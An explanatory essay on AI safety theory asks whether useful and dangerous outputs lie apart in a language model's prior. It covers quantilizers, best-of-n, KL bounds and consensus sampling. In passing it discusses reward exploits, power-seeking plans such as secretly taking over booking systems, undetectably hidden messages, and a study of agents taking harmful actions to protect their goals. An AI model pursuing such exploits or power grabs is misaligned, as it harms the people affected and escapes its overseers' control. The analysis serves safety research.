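# Whether useful and dangerous outputs lie in different parts of the tail of a model trained on human data

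## Search over a model of human writing, and why staying close to it is thought safe

A large language model is trained on a very large collection of human writing to predict text. Given any text, it returns a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Most people use these models only after further training has turned them into assistants or agents. Safety researchers are interested in the predictive model in its own right, because it roughly estimates how likely people are to write any given text.

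A developer can draw ten thousand attempts at a plan or a proof from a model trained on human writing, rank them and keep the best, which may be far better than what people usually produce. It may also be harmful in a way the ranking missed. One safety argument holds that the risk stays manageable as long as the search stays close to what the model would have written anyway, since people hardly ever write things that cause catastrophes. The objection is that people hardly ever write superhuman plans either, so a limit strict enough to exclude the catastrophes excludes the plans too. Which side is right depends on where useful and dangerous outputs lie in the model's distribution.

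### A probability for every output

The model predicts one token at a time, and the probability of a whole text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, therefore treat a language model as a probability distribution over complete sequences. When the training data come from people and nobody has yet selected among the outputs, that distribution is the human-data prior, or "the prior".

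Any single long output has a tiny probability, whether it is harmless or monstrous, so it makes little sense to call one rare. If a model gives each token of a 300-token answer a probability of one half, for example, the whole answer has a probability of about one in 10^90. The claim that dangerous outputs are rare is about a kind of output, whose probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its members. That sum is the chance that one draw from the model is of that kind.

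### How selection moves the probability

Selection ranks outputs by a numerical score. The score might come from a second model trained on human ratings, a set of software tests, or the profit a trading plan makes in simulation. Selection here means any procedure that shifts probability toward high-scoring outputs, and the theory is mostly about three such procedures.

Best-of-n, the simplest search method, draws n independent outputs from the prior and returns the one with the highest score (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*). The best of a hundred draws has about a 63 percent chance of being in the top 1 percent of the prior by score, compared with 1 percent for a single draw.

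A quantilizer samples at random from the top fraction q of the prior, ranked by score. At q = 1 it imitates the prior. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches picking the top-scoring output among those the prior can produce at all. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, in which the score steers the system toward good outcomes and a distribution of actions, weighted by how likely a human is to take them, steers it toward predictable ones.

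Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, adjusting its parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Korbak and colleagues point out that, without any restraint, the optimum of this process is a model that puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. Developers usually restrain it by subtracting from the score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. This divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from the new model, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output is under the new model than under the original. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2.

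The penalised problem has an exact solution, in which Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one:

new probability = prior probability × exp(score / β) / Z

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.5, a one-point advantage in score multiplies an output's odds against a rival by about 7.4. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and the score as the evidence. An output with zero probability under the prior stays at zero, whatever its score.

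### Improbable outputs and valuable outputs

People who discuss search over a model often say that it reaches into "the tail" of the distribution, but "the tail" can mean two things. The low-probability tail is the set of outputs that have little probability under the prior. The high-value tail is the small share of the prior's outputs that do best on the task.

The high-value tail and the low-probability tail can contain very different outputs. Suppose a model of club chess players, whose output is a single move, gives a winning sacrifice a probability of 3 percent and a pointless surrender of the queen 0.01 percent. The sacrifice is in the high-value tail because few of the model's moves achieve as much, but at 3 percent it is not improbable. Giving away the queen is very improbable and achieves nothing. Similarly, a page of random characters is much deeper in the low-probability tail than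 a good proof of the same length.

None of the selection procedures rewards improbability itself. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of every output above its cutoff by the same factor, however likely the output was, and discards the rest. Strong selection therefore favors strange outputs only when they score well, but a high score doesn't guarantee that an output is valuable. An output that earns its score through a flaw in the scoring is an exploit. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a harmless one, in which a system learned to play a boat-racing game by circling forever to hit one boost, earning points without finishing the race. Taylor's example, which MIRI quotes, is a system that is meant to make money on the stock market but whose score ignores whether it crashes the market along the way.

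### The anchoring argument

The idea of staying close to a human-data prior is old in machine learning. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) states it for the KL penalty: if a very bad outcome is unlikely under the base model, the penalty keeps it very unlikely after training. This anchoring argument has the following premises.

1. Under the human-data prior, all dangerous outputs taken together have a small probability, d.
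2. The selection procedure makes no output more than M times as likely as it was under the prior.
3. Therefore, after selection, dangerous outputs taken together have a probability of at most M × d.

If one in a billion outputs drawn from the prior is dangerous, and selection raises no output's probability by more than a factor of a thousand, then at most one in a million selected outputs is dangerous.

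The first premise is an empirical claim that people seldom produce dangerous outputs and that the model has copied their reluctance. Cohen and colleagues doubt that learned imitators show this reluctance in unfamiliar situations. The second premise is a property of the algorithm, which a developer can prove mathematically. The combination is attractive because nobody has to specify which outputs are dangerous. The bound holds for any set of outputs, including harms that no inspector would recognise.

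That feature matters most when inspecting an output can't show whether it is safe. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) notes that a model can hide a secret message in an image, or a vulnerability in a long program, in ways that provably can't be detected from the output alone. The paper's method applies the same multiplicative reasoning to several models. It draws a candidate from one of k models at random and computes the probability that each of the k models gives it. It then accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities divided by the average of all k. After R rejections it declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, whichever models those are and however "unsafe" is defined. This bound is useful only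 if those models give unsafe outputs a probability far below 1/R, which is again the first premise of the anchoring argument.

The bound applies to a single selection. If a system chooses a plan in two stages and each stage can multiply probabilities by 8, some pairs of choices can become 64 times as likely. Over a long chain of choices, the increase soon exceeds any safety margin. MIRI lists poor behaviour in repeated games among the known weaknesses of quantilizers, and Kalai and colleagues warn that the information a model can leak accumulates over repeated calls.

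### What a quantilizer guarantees

For quantilizers the multiplier M is 1/q. The procedure keeps the top fraction q of the prior and rescales it so that the probabilities again add up to one. Each surviving output therefore has its probability divided by q, and every other output drops to zero. (An output that straddles the cutoff gets something in between.) Write P for the prior, Q for the quantilizer, and c for any cost that is never negative. Then:

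Q(y) ≤ P(y) / q for every output y, and so

Σ Q(y)·c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P(y)·c(y).

The left side of the second line is the expected cost of using the quantilizer, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of drawing straight from the prior. According to MIRI, the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the prior, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. Nobody needs to know the cost function to apply this bound. The cost could be the number of people a plan kills. It could also be 1 for dangerous outputs and 0 for the rest, in which case the second line is the anchoring argument with 1/q in place of M.

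Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer achieves the highest expected score of any procedure that keeps expected cost within 1/q times the prior's for every possible cost function. If a procedure made even one output more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the prior, a cost function that assigned cost only to that output would break the bound. Every procedure that meets the bound must therefore keep each output's probability within 1/q times its prior probability. The way to maximize expected score under that cap is to give the highest-scoring outputs as much probability as the cap allows and the rest none, which is what a q-quantilizer does.

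Carey points out that a method that maximizes a weighted sum of imitation and optimization can settle on one fixed action. Where the actions form a continuum, any single action has probability zero under the demonstrations, so the possible loss is unbounded. To bound it, the method has to keep its output spread out, which adding a term for human-likeness to the score does not ensure.

MIRI's examples show the kind of failure that Taylor hoped to prevent. A system told to reduce cancer might do so by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. A system with almost any task might seize resources to help complete it. If such policies are very unlikely under the base distribution, a quantilizer will seldom choose them, even when a carelessly designed score ranks them at the top. For the same reason, it will seldom hand the whole task to an unrestrained maximizer.

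### The same cap for best-of-n, and what KL adds

Best-of-n follows nearly the same rule. An output can win only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its prior probability. Beirami and colleagues give an exact formula consistent with this limit. If F is the share of the prior that scores no higher than a given output, and F⁻ is the share that scores strictly lower, the output wins with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, which never exceeds n × (F − F⁻). Drawing ten thousand outputs and keeping the best therefore makes any given output at most ten thousand times as likely.

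Researchers more often report the distance in KL divergence. For years they treated the formula log n − (n − 1)/n as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. With n = 10,000, the bound is about 8.2 nats, or 11.8 bits. The true figure can be much lower. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, best-of-n can't move it further than log 2, about 0.7 nats, however large n is. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the bound to infinite sets of outputs and to more realistic scores, including scores with ties.

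A small KL divergence is a weaker guarantee than a cap on how much any output's probability can be multiplied. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and prior probabilities over all outputs, so a procedure can stay within a KL limit and still make one rare event much more likely. Suppose dangerous outputs have a prior probability of one in a billion. Best-of-10,000 can raise that to one in a hundred thousand at most, but a procedure known only to stay within 8.2 nats of the prior could raise it to about 43 percent. The anchoring argument's assurance that bad outcomes "remain very unlikely" therefore requires a KL limit that is small compared with the negative logarithm of their prior probability (about 20.7 nats for one in a billion).

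KL also limits how much selection can raise the average score. Mroueh shows that if scores under the prior have light tails, falling off at least as fast as a bell curve, the average can rise by at most σ × √(2 × KL), where σ measures the spread of the scores. For best-of-10,000, that limit is about 4σ. Squaring the number of draws, to a hundred million, raises it only to about 5.9σ, but the cap on how much likelier a dangerous output can become grows ten-thousandfold. With light tails, each further improvement therefore greatly reduces the safety margin. Heavier tails allow larger gains for the same KL.

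### When the guarantee is worth having

Carey's paper works out whether a guarantee of "at most 100 times the prior's expected harm" is excellent or useless. It poses what Carey calls a robust reward problem, in which the true performance of an output is the sum of an explicit reward, which is the score, and an implicit reward that the designer failed to write down. The system never sees the implicit reward, but it has human demonstrations. Carey assumes that the implicit reward, averaged over these demonstrations, is no worse than −k. This means that teachers do not often make the mistakes they forget to mention.

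If the implicit reward is never positive, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected score minus k/q. For a quantilizer to be useful, hidden losses must be rare or mild in what people do, so that k is small, and a modest improvement on people must be enough, so that q need not be tiny. Suppose human demonstrators lose 0.1 points on average to errors that the score ignores. Plain imitation then loses no more than 0.1, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might lose up to 10. The quantilizer offers a better guarantee than imitation only if the top 1 percent of demonstrations outscore the average by more than 9.9 points, which they won't on many tasks.

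The guarantee also assumes that hidden effects are losses, not gains. Suppose that ordinary human actions carry large unseen harms and equally large unseen benefits, which cancel on average, so the demonstrations look fine. A quantilizer could keep the harmful actions, make them 1/q times as common, and drop the beneficial ones that had offset them. In Carey's version of Taylor's theorem, unseen benefits of up to c weaken the guarantee by a further c × (1 − q)/q, which is 99c when q = 0.01. If unseen benefits have no upper limit but losses do, the best guarantee comes from either pure optimization or pure imitation. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

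Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, while true performance meant staying up and moving ahead. Ordinary reinforcement learning earned high scores but had poor true performance on all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, a car between two hills and a pinball game. Only the pinball game met the theorem's conditions. The quantilizers there learned from just 380 recorded games and only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes, so the result reflects the difficulty of building a quantilizer more than it reflects on the mathematics.

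### The inseparability claim

Proponents of anchoring have always conceded that it sacrifices some benefits. MIRI's announcement says that systems that avoid extraordinary strategies reduce both the benefits and the risks of smarter-than-human AI. Cohen and colleagues note that staying near a base model limits the upside of reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues accept that their method may discard better answers, because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one.

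This concession is the basis for an objection, the inseparability claim, which is that the theorems are correct but protect only systems too weak to be worth protecting. The claim rests on the following premises.

1. Useful superhuman outputs are ones that people almost never produce, so under the human-data prior they have a small total probability, u.
2. To deliver such outputs reliably, selection must raise their probability from u to something near one, which requires a multiplier of about 1/u.
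3. A limit on how far selection may move from the prior applies to all outputs alike. It allows a dangerous output that scores well the same multiplier as a useful one.
4. Among the outputs that score well enough for selection to favour them, dangerous ones are roughly as common as useful superhuman ones, or more common.
5. Therefore any limit loose enough to let useful superhuman outputs through lets dangerous ones through as well, and any limit tight enough to exclude the dangerous outputs excludes the useful ones.

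## What it would mean for useful and dangerous outputs to lie apart

The inseparability claim depends most on its fourth premise, that among the outputs selection would favour, dangerous ones are at least about as common as useful superhuman ones. People tend to infer this from the rarity of both. Adam Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, points out that a model that writes a single plan in the voice of a good person is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry, because the base distribution gives both outcomes low probability. He concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model underneath it to the extent that it is more powerful. But one rare kind of output can be a million times rarer than another, and the two can overlap almost completely or hardly at all. Whether Jermyn's conclusion follows depends on the relative frequency and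 overlap of dangerous and useful outputs, which nobody can estimate without a definition of "dangerous" that a tester could apply.

### Three kinds of dangerous output

Researchers use words like "bad" and "unsafe" for at least three kinds of output: exploits, harmful content and plans that take power.

A tester can classify an output as an exploit if its score is above one threshold and its true value, measured separately, is below another. Carey defines specification gaming in nearly the same way, as high explicit reward with poor performance by the designer's standards. Carey's examples include simulated creatures that evolved to move fast by growing large legs and falling over, and simulated swimmers that drew free energy from errors in the collision physics. The separate measurement has to reflect what the designer wanted, which isn't always obvious. In the pinball game that Carey used,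 a player can keep the ball trapped between two bumpers indefinitely by nudging the table. The player does earn the points, and some designers would admire the trick. It counted as an exploit only because Carey stipulated a penalty for the time the ball spends there.

Harmful content is text that does damage when somebody reads it or follows it, such as hate speech or instructions for making a weapon. A grader can usually judge it from the prompt and the text. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), GPT-4o graded responses 2 for safe, 1 for mild toxicity, stereotypes or subtly harmful guidance, and 0 for clearly harmful material. This scale is crude but repeatable, although the grading prompt ends with a request for a 1, 2 or 3, which doesn't match it. Any rate of harmful content also applies only to the prompts used to measure it. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned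 LLMs* (2026) describes a training penalty that keeps a model close to its original version on prompts that come with a safety guardrail, but the penalty doesn't limit how often the model produces unsafe text in plain chat.

Plans that take power are the hardest to test for. A plan counts as one if carrying it out would give the system, or whoever controls it, money, access or influence that the task didn't grant and that other people couldn't easily take back. The wording may not reveal this, since a plan to buy up the supply of an industrial chemical can read like any other business memo. A tester has to run the plan in a simulation, or ask experts to trace its effects, and compare who controls what before and after.

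These kinds of dangerous output relate to value differently, so they need separate treatment. An exploit has low value by definition, so it can appear among high-scoring outputs but never among high-value ones. A plan that involves taking power may do the task very well, and harmful content may or may not help with the task. A model that rarely writes hate speech could still often write plans that involve taking power.

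### Four senses of "apart"

Suppose a hospital asks a model how to shorten its waiting list for operations, and the model can produce only six outputs. Each output has a score out of 10 for how much it shortens the list, and a true value out of 10 for how much sooner patients have their operations.

| Output | Kind | Prior probability | Score | True value | Seeks new access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
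| Open the operating theatres on Saturdays | Safe | 92.949% | 4 | 4 | No |
| Schedule operations by a method better than any in use | Safe | 0.04% | 9 | 9 | No |
| Strike off every patient who misses one phone call | Exploit | 6% | 10 | 0 | No |
| A circular with the names and diagnoses of patients who missed appointments | Harmful content | 1% | 4 | 4 | No |
| Secretly take control of neighbouring hospitals' booking systems | Takes power | 0.01% | 9 | 9 | Yes |
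| A page of nonsense | Safe | 0.001% | 0 | 0 | No |

An output counts as useful here if its true value is at least 8. Only the new scheduling method and the takeover of the booking systems qualify.

Useful and dangerous outputs lie apart in probability if a developer can exclude the dangerous ones and keep the useful ones by refusing every output below some probability. Here, a cutoff of 0.02 percent excludes the takeover, which is half as probable as the cutoff, and keeps the scheduling method, which is twice as probable. It also excludes the harmless page of nonsense. But no such cutoff can exclude the exploit and keep the scheduling method, because the exploit is 150 times as probable as the scheduling method.

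Improbability offers a further protection during reinforcement learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy gradient methods, which learn from samples of the model's own outputs. It finds that errors in the reward are harmless when they concern outputs that are improbable under the current model. An output that rarely appears in the samples contributes almost nothing to the update, however wrongly the reward model scores it. But a brilliant output that never appears contributes nothing either, so the protection helps a developer who wants both safety and brilliance only if the brilliant outputs are clearly more probable than the dangerous ones.

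Outputs can also lie apart in score, when some range of scores includes the useful ones and excludes the dangerous ones. In the hospital example, keeping only scores of 8 or 9 excludes the exploit and the circular, but not the takeover, which has the same score as the scheduling method. An ordinary quantilizer does worse because it has no upper cutoff. With q at 6 percent, it returns the exploit every time. In 2023 Alex Altair asked why quantilizers don't also cut off the upper end of the distribution, in a question listed on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page. Cutting off the top can help when errors in the score grow quickly toward the extreme, but the developer has to know roughly where those errors start.

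*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) computes exact results for a similar toy model with five outputs and two flawed scores. The average true reward under the base distribution is 0.3085. One score overrates two rare, poor outputs. Optimizing it first raises the true reward to about 0.666, then lowers it to 0.398 as the optimization gets stronger. The other score makes its largest error on an output that is already common, and optimizing it lowers the true reward from the beginning. Even a method that could change the distribution only within fixed bounds ended with a true reward of about 0.042 and a score of 0.870. Staying close to the base distribution gives little protection from an exploit that people often produce.

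For somebody who needs a very good plan, the most important kind of separation is that few of the outputs at each level of value are dangerous. The circular makes up about 1 percent of the hospital model's outputs at a true value of 4, and the takeover makes up 20 percent (0.01 out of 0.05) at a true value of 9. The dangerous share can be low even if dangerous and useful outputs get identical scores, as long as there are few enough dangerous outputs in total.

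Finally, useful and dangerous outputs can differ in some other feature that a developer can observe. In the table, only the takeover seeks access the hospital hasn't given. A rule against seeking such access would remove the takeover and keep every other output, including the exploit and the circular. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) assumes a more abstract separation. It treats each prompt and response as a point in a high-dimensional space taken from a language model's internals. It assumes that the score and the true reward agree along a few directions in this space and may differ arbitrarily along the rest. Under that assumption, a high score that comes from the other directions is a reason to suspect an output, whether it is common or rare.

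### The ratio of dangerous to useful outputs

The protection given by the cap in the anchoring argument depends on the ratio of h, the total prior probability of dangerous outputs, to u, the total prior probability of useful ones. Suppose, as the best case for selection, that the score ranks outputs by true value without error. The useful outputs then fill the top fraction u of the ranking. A quantilizer with q larger than u returns a useful output with probability u/q, so a developer who wants a useful output nine times out of ten has to set q no higher than about 1.1 × u.

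A quantilizer therefore needs q near u to be reliably useful. The 1/q cap then limits the probability that it returns something dangerous to about h/u.

Suppose h is one in a million and u is one in 10,000. The worst case is then 1 percent. If useful outputs are also as rare as one in a million, the worst case is 100 percent and the guarantee is worthless. Jermyn's two outcomes are both unlikely, but they could still produce either a low worst case or a high one. If one draw in 10,000 solved the chemistry problem and one in a billion contained a takeover, the worst case would be one in 100,000.

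The ratio applies only to procedures that cap the multiplier, which a KL limit doesn't do. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, to show that an unsafe rate can change by at most √(KL/2). Under this bound, even a limit of 0.02 nats allows a rise of 10 percentage points, however small h was.

The choice of prior also matters. In a 2021 note in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, Carey suggests modelling a language model that continues a prompt as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a person would write that prompt. That probability is usually tiny, so the guarantee is very weak. Anyone using h/u should therefore measure h and u on the model's responses to the prompt in question. If a developer measures h on ordinary human writing and then tells the model that the greatest strategist of the century wrote the plan that follows,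 the measured h may not apply, because prompting the model this way already amounts to a good deal of selection.

### From the worst case to the actual risk

The ratio h/u is the risk if every dangerous output is also useful. In general, Bayes' rule gives:

P(dangerous given high value) = h × P(high value given dangerous) / u

When the score ranks perfectly and q equals u, the quantilizer returns the high-value outputs in their prior proportions and nothing else. The left side of the formula is then the actual risk. Dividing it by h gives the enrichment, which is how many times more common dangerous outputs are among high-value outputs than in the prior as a whole:

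enrichment = P(high value given dangerous) / u

The same number is also the success rate of dangerous outputs divided by the success rate of all outputs. A researcher can therefore estimate it by checking successful outputs for danger or dangerous outputs for success. The figures below are again illustrative.

| h | u | Share of dangerous outputs with high value | Enrichment | Actual risk | Worst case |
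|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in a million | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | All | 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | Half | 500,000 | 50% | 100% |

With an enrichment of 1, danger and value are independent, and the risk is h however strict the selection. A developer could then demand one-in-a-billion plans without making any single plan more likely to be dangerous. If all dangerous outputs succeed, the risk is 10,000 times as high, even with the same h, u and q. The theorem about quantilizers gives the same bound in both cases, because the bound has to hold in the worst case.

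The inseparability claim is correct when the risk is 50 percent, meaning that half of the useful outputs are dangerous. This requires h multiplied by the success rate of dangerous outputs to equal half of u. Dangerous outputs must therefore be at least half as common in the prior as useful ones, and if they are exactly half as common, they must all succeed. If h is a hundredth of u, at most 1 percent of useful outputs are dangerous, whatever the enrichment. The claim is about the relative sizes of h and u, so it doesn't follow from both being small.

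A low risk per plan may still be too high if a system returns many plans. A system that returns a million plans, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, has about a 63 percent chance of causing at least one. One commenter on Jermyn's post expected the purely statistical trade-off between safety and filtering to matter fairly little, and worried more that the training distribution isn't safe to begin with, which in the formula means that h is too high. If h is one in a thousand and u is one in 10,000, an enrichment of only 10 gives a risk of 1 percent.

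For exploits, the formula has to use "high score" instead of "high value", since an exploit never has high value. The hospital model's exploit has a prior probability of 6 percent and the top score. The three outputs with scores of 9 or more have a total probability of 6.05 percent, so a quantilizer with q set to 6.05 percent returns the exploit 99 percent of the time and the new scheduling method less than 1 percent of the time. Here the flawed score ruins usefulness as well as safety, and no value of q fixes the problem.

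### How enrichment changes as the task gets harder

As a user demands more, u falls. If dangerous outputs fail more often at the same rate as everything else, enrichment stays constant and the risk doesn't grow. If they keep succeeding on tasks where nearly everything else fails, enrichment grows in proportion to 1/u. (Plans that gather resources might do this, since resources help with many hard tasks.)

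The result is sensitive to how the value of dangerous outputs is distributed. Suppose the values of ordinary and dangerous outputs both follow bell curves with the same spread, but the average for dangerous outputs is one standard deviation higher. The enrichment is then about 33 among the top one in 10,000 outputs and about 87 among the top one in a million. If dangerous outputs are instead no better on average but vary twice as widely, the enrichment is about 315 and about 8,700 at the same cutoffs. With h at one in a million, the risk in this second case rises from about 0.03 percent at the first cutoff to about 0.9 percent at the second. Finding that dangerous plans are on average no more effective than safe ones would therefore be poor reassurance, because the risk depends on how often they do extremely well.

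*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) measures something close to P(dangerous given success) in trained agents. It splits the rate of harmful actions into the probability that a run resolves a conflict and the fraction of resolved runs that are harmful. In one environment these were 0.768 and 0.590, which multiply to a harmful-action rate of 0.453. Although more than half of the resolved runs were harmful, the enrichment was only about 1.3 (0.590 divided by 0.453), because harmful actions were so common overall. Conversely, the risk can be negligible even with an enrichment of 1,000 if h is small enough.

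In another environment, 25 of the 94 conflicts had no resolved run at all, so the harmful fraction was undefined for them. The same difficulty is greater in the high-value tail of a human-data prior. If u is one in 10,000 and the actual risk is one in 100,000, a researcher needs about a billion draws, on average, to see one output that is both useful and dangerous.

### Two pictures of quantilization

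*Thoughts on Quantilizers*, a June 2017 post in the series that Stuart Armstrong indexed in *New(ish) AI control ideas* (2015), describes two ways an action's score might relate to its cost, which is the amount by which the score exceeds the action's true value. In the first, most actions have modest scores and low costs, a smaller group has higher scores and still low costs, and a much smaller group has the highest scores and very high costs. In the second, every action with a high score also has a high cost. A quantilizer may work in the first case but is hopeless in the second.

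Even if useful and dangerous outputs lie apart, a quantilizer can fail in two ways. If q is too large, it selects too many mediocre outputs. If q is too small, everything it selects is dangerous. Suppose the top one in a million of the prior is dangerous and the next one in 10,000 is useful and safe. At a q of 1 percent, only about 1 percent of the quantilizer's outputs are useful. At one in 10,000, about 99 percent are useful and safe and 1 percent are dangerous, while at one in a million, all of them are dangerous.

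*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a range of this sort exists under fairly general conditions. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a score causes a catastrophe unless people specify the score with an astronomical number of bits of information about what they want. But an agent that stays close enough to a base distribution of policies can improve on present performance by maximizing some score, however few bits people can supply. The result requires that some policies in the base distribution already do better than others. It doesn't establish how large the improvement is, so it doesn't show that the safe range extends as far as superhuman plans.

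The 2017 post attributes the unfavourable picture mainly to a terrible choice of score. That explanation is fair when the harmful actions are exploits, since a better score would rank them lower. It is less convincing for plans that take power. If every plan that achieves the goal requires taking control of other people's resources, then no acceptable plan exists, and a better score would only show this.

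The post also suggests making the favourable picture more likely by choosing tasks that people already know how to do safely. Its example is a system that has the necessary steel and machinery within reach and whose goal is to make one paperclip, with no credit for making more. People can predict that a safe method exists, and where there is one safe method there are probably many similar ones, so safe successes should have a decent share of the probability. The argument depends on people being able to foresee a safe method, which they usually can't when nobody knows how to do the task.

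### Does a limit on bits make safety and usefulness cost the same?

The LessWrong user itaibn0 makes a more sweeping objection in the 2021 post *Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output*, arguing that a quantilizer is equivalent to a perfect optimizer that has to describe its strategy in about log₂(1/q) bits. If q is one in a million, that is about 20 bits.

If a strategy with an n-bit description turns up about once in 2ⁿ random strategies, a quantilizer with q near 1/2ⁿ does about as well as the best strategy that an n-bit optimizer could describe. Conversely, if a numbered list of random draws is fixed in advance, about one draw in 2ⁿ passes the quantilizer's cutoff. The first such draw therefore has a number around 2ⁿ, which takes about n bits to write, so an n-bit optimizer can point to that draw or to a better one. Both directions hold only up to a constant number of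 extra bits. The post concludes that quantilizers are a failure too, because MIRI had already considered controlling AI by restricting its output and had mostly found the idea unsatisfactory.

The equivalence is a useful way of counting, and it fits best-of-n well, because choosing one of a million draws takes about 20 bits. But it doesn't show that useful and dangerous outputs take the same number of bits to reach. Reaching a set of outputs with prior probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits. If u is one in 10,000 and h is one in a million, useful outputs take about 13.3 bits and dangerous outputs take about 19.9. The difference, about 6.6 bits, is log₂(u/h), and 1/2 to the power 6.6 is about 1 percent, the same worst case as before. Both sets take the same number of bits only if h equals u, which anyone making the objection would have to prove.

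The number of bits needed also depends on the distribution that the quantilizer samples from. Commenters on the post gave the example of a robot that makes coffee. Nearly all random motor commands make it twitch on the floor, so a quantilizer over random commands needs an extremely small q to produce any coffee. If people instead steer the robot by joystick and succeed half the time, and a model is trained to imitate them, a quantilizer over that model with q at 25 percent (2 bits of selection) makes coffee more reliably than the people did. With so little selection, it is also very unlikely to do anything that the joystick operators would hardly ever do.

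The objection is much stronger for a prior over random programs, where a strategy's probability depends mainly on the length of its description. A short program that maximizes some quantity without restraint could be far more probable than a long one that does a job carefully. Then h could exceed u, and a budget large enough to allow the careful program would also allow the unrestrained one. The post's assumption about random strategies describes this kind of prior, which differs from a model of human writing.

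Taylor hoped that developers could do better than a proportional trade between benefits and harms. According to MIRI, the quantilizer paper proposes "targeted impact", in which a system needs to have low impact only in some restricted domain, so that its benefits can grow faster than its harms. Jermyn couldn't see where the improvement came from, because the resulting algorithm looked the same as an ordinary quantilizer.

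Training methods provide better evidence that making a model safer doesn't reduce its usefulness by a fixed amount. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) compares RePULSe with a standard reinforcement learning method whose reward the researchers had modified to discourage bad outputs. RePULSe produced bad outputs less often at a similar average return. Some trade-off remains for any method, and the paper sketches why. Among the policies that reach the highest possible return, one produces the fewest bad outputs. If that policy still produces some, any policy that produces fewer must have a lower return. This holds for nearly any prior, but the loss in return could be anything from a hundredth of a point to most of what the model can do.

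## Whether rare outputs are more dangerous than common ones

The probability of a single text measures hardly anything that a safety researcher cares about, and the probability of a whole kind of output is a poor guide to whether that kind is harmful. The anchoring argument is easy to confuse with the simpler idea that less probable outputs are likely to be more dangerous. If that idea were true, a developer could make a system safer by discarding outputs that are improbable under the prior. Superhuman plans would also be suspect just for being rare, which would support the inseparability claim.

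### Every long text is improbable

Any long answer has a tiny probability, whatever it contains. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that a random draw almost never produces even the model's most probable text. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.45 at every step, the text made only of those tokens has a probability of about one in 2,900 after ten tokens, and about one in 5 × 10^34 after a hundred. This is a reason to doubt that ranking texts by probability would put ordinary ones near the top and strange ones near the bottom.

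Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, explain this with a biased coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. The most probable sequence of twenty flips is all heads, which has a probability of 0.08 percent, about 160 times that of any particular sequence of 14 heads and 6 tails. But there are 38,760 such sequences, so 14 heads in some order comes up about 19 percent of the time, and 13, 14 or 15 heads more than half the time. Twenty heads in a row would seem odd to anyone who saw it, even though no other sequence is more probable.

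In information theory, the "typical set" is the group of outcomes that together have nearly all the probability. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that language models have one too. As a generated text gets longer, its average negative log-probability per token almost certainly approaches a benchmark, the average uncertainty of the distributions from which the model drew those tokens. The model would hardly ever write a long text that is much more predictable or much more surprising than its benchmark. Texts close to their benchmarks are a vanishingly small share of all grammatical texts.

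Nearly all long texts that a model writes therefore pass the same test of typicality, whether they are dangerous or not. A very rare kind of dangerous text could still be concentrated among the few that fail. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but it gives no reason to expect it.

The most probable texts are often dull and repetitive. Ahmed and Singh cite experiments in which readers' opinion of a text rises with its probability up to a point and then falls.

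The useful measure for a developer is the total probability of a kind of output. Suppose a model can word a shop's plan to cut prices in a million ways, each with a probability of one in a billion. It can also produce a chain letter, which has only one wording, with a probability of one in a million. Each wording of the plan is a thousand times less probable than the chain letter, but the model produces some version of the plan a thousand times as often.

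### Probability depends on the encoding

For continuous data such as images, a model computes a density, which is probability per unit of volume. The volume depends on the coordinates used to record the data. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that a reversible change of coordinates, which loses no information, can give the points almost any densities, as long as those densities vary continuously and stay above some positive minimum. This holds even for a perfect model.

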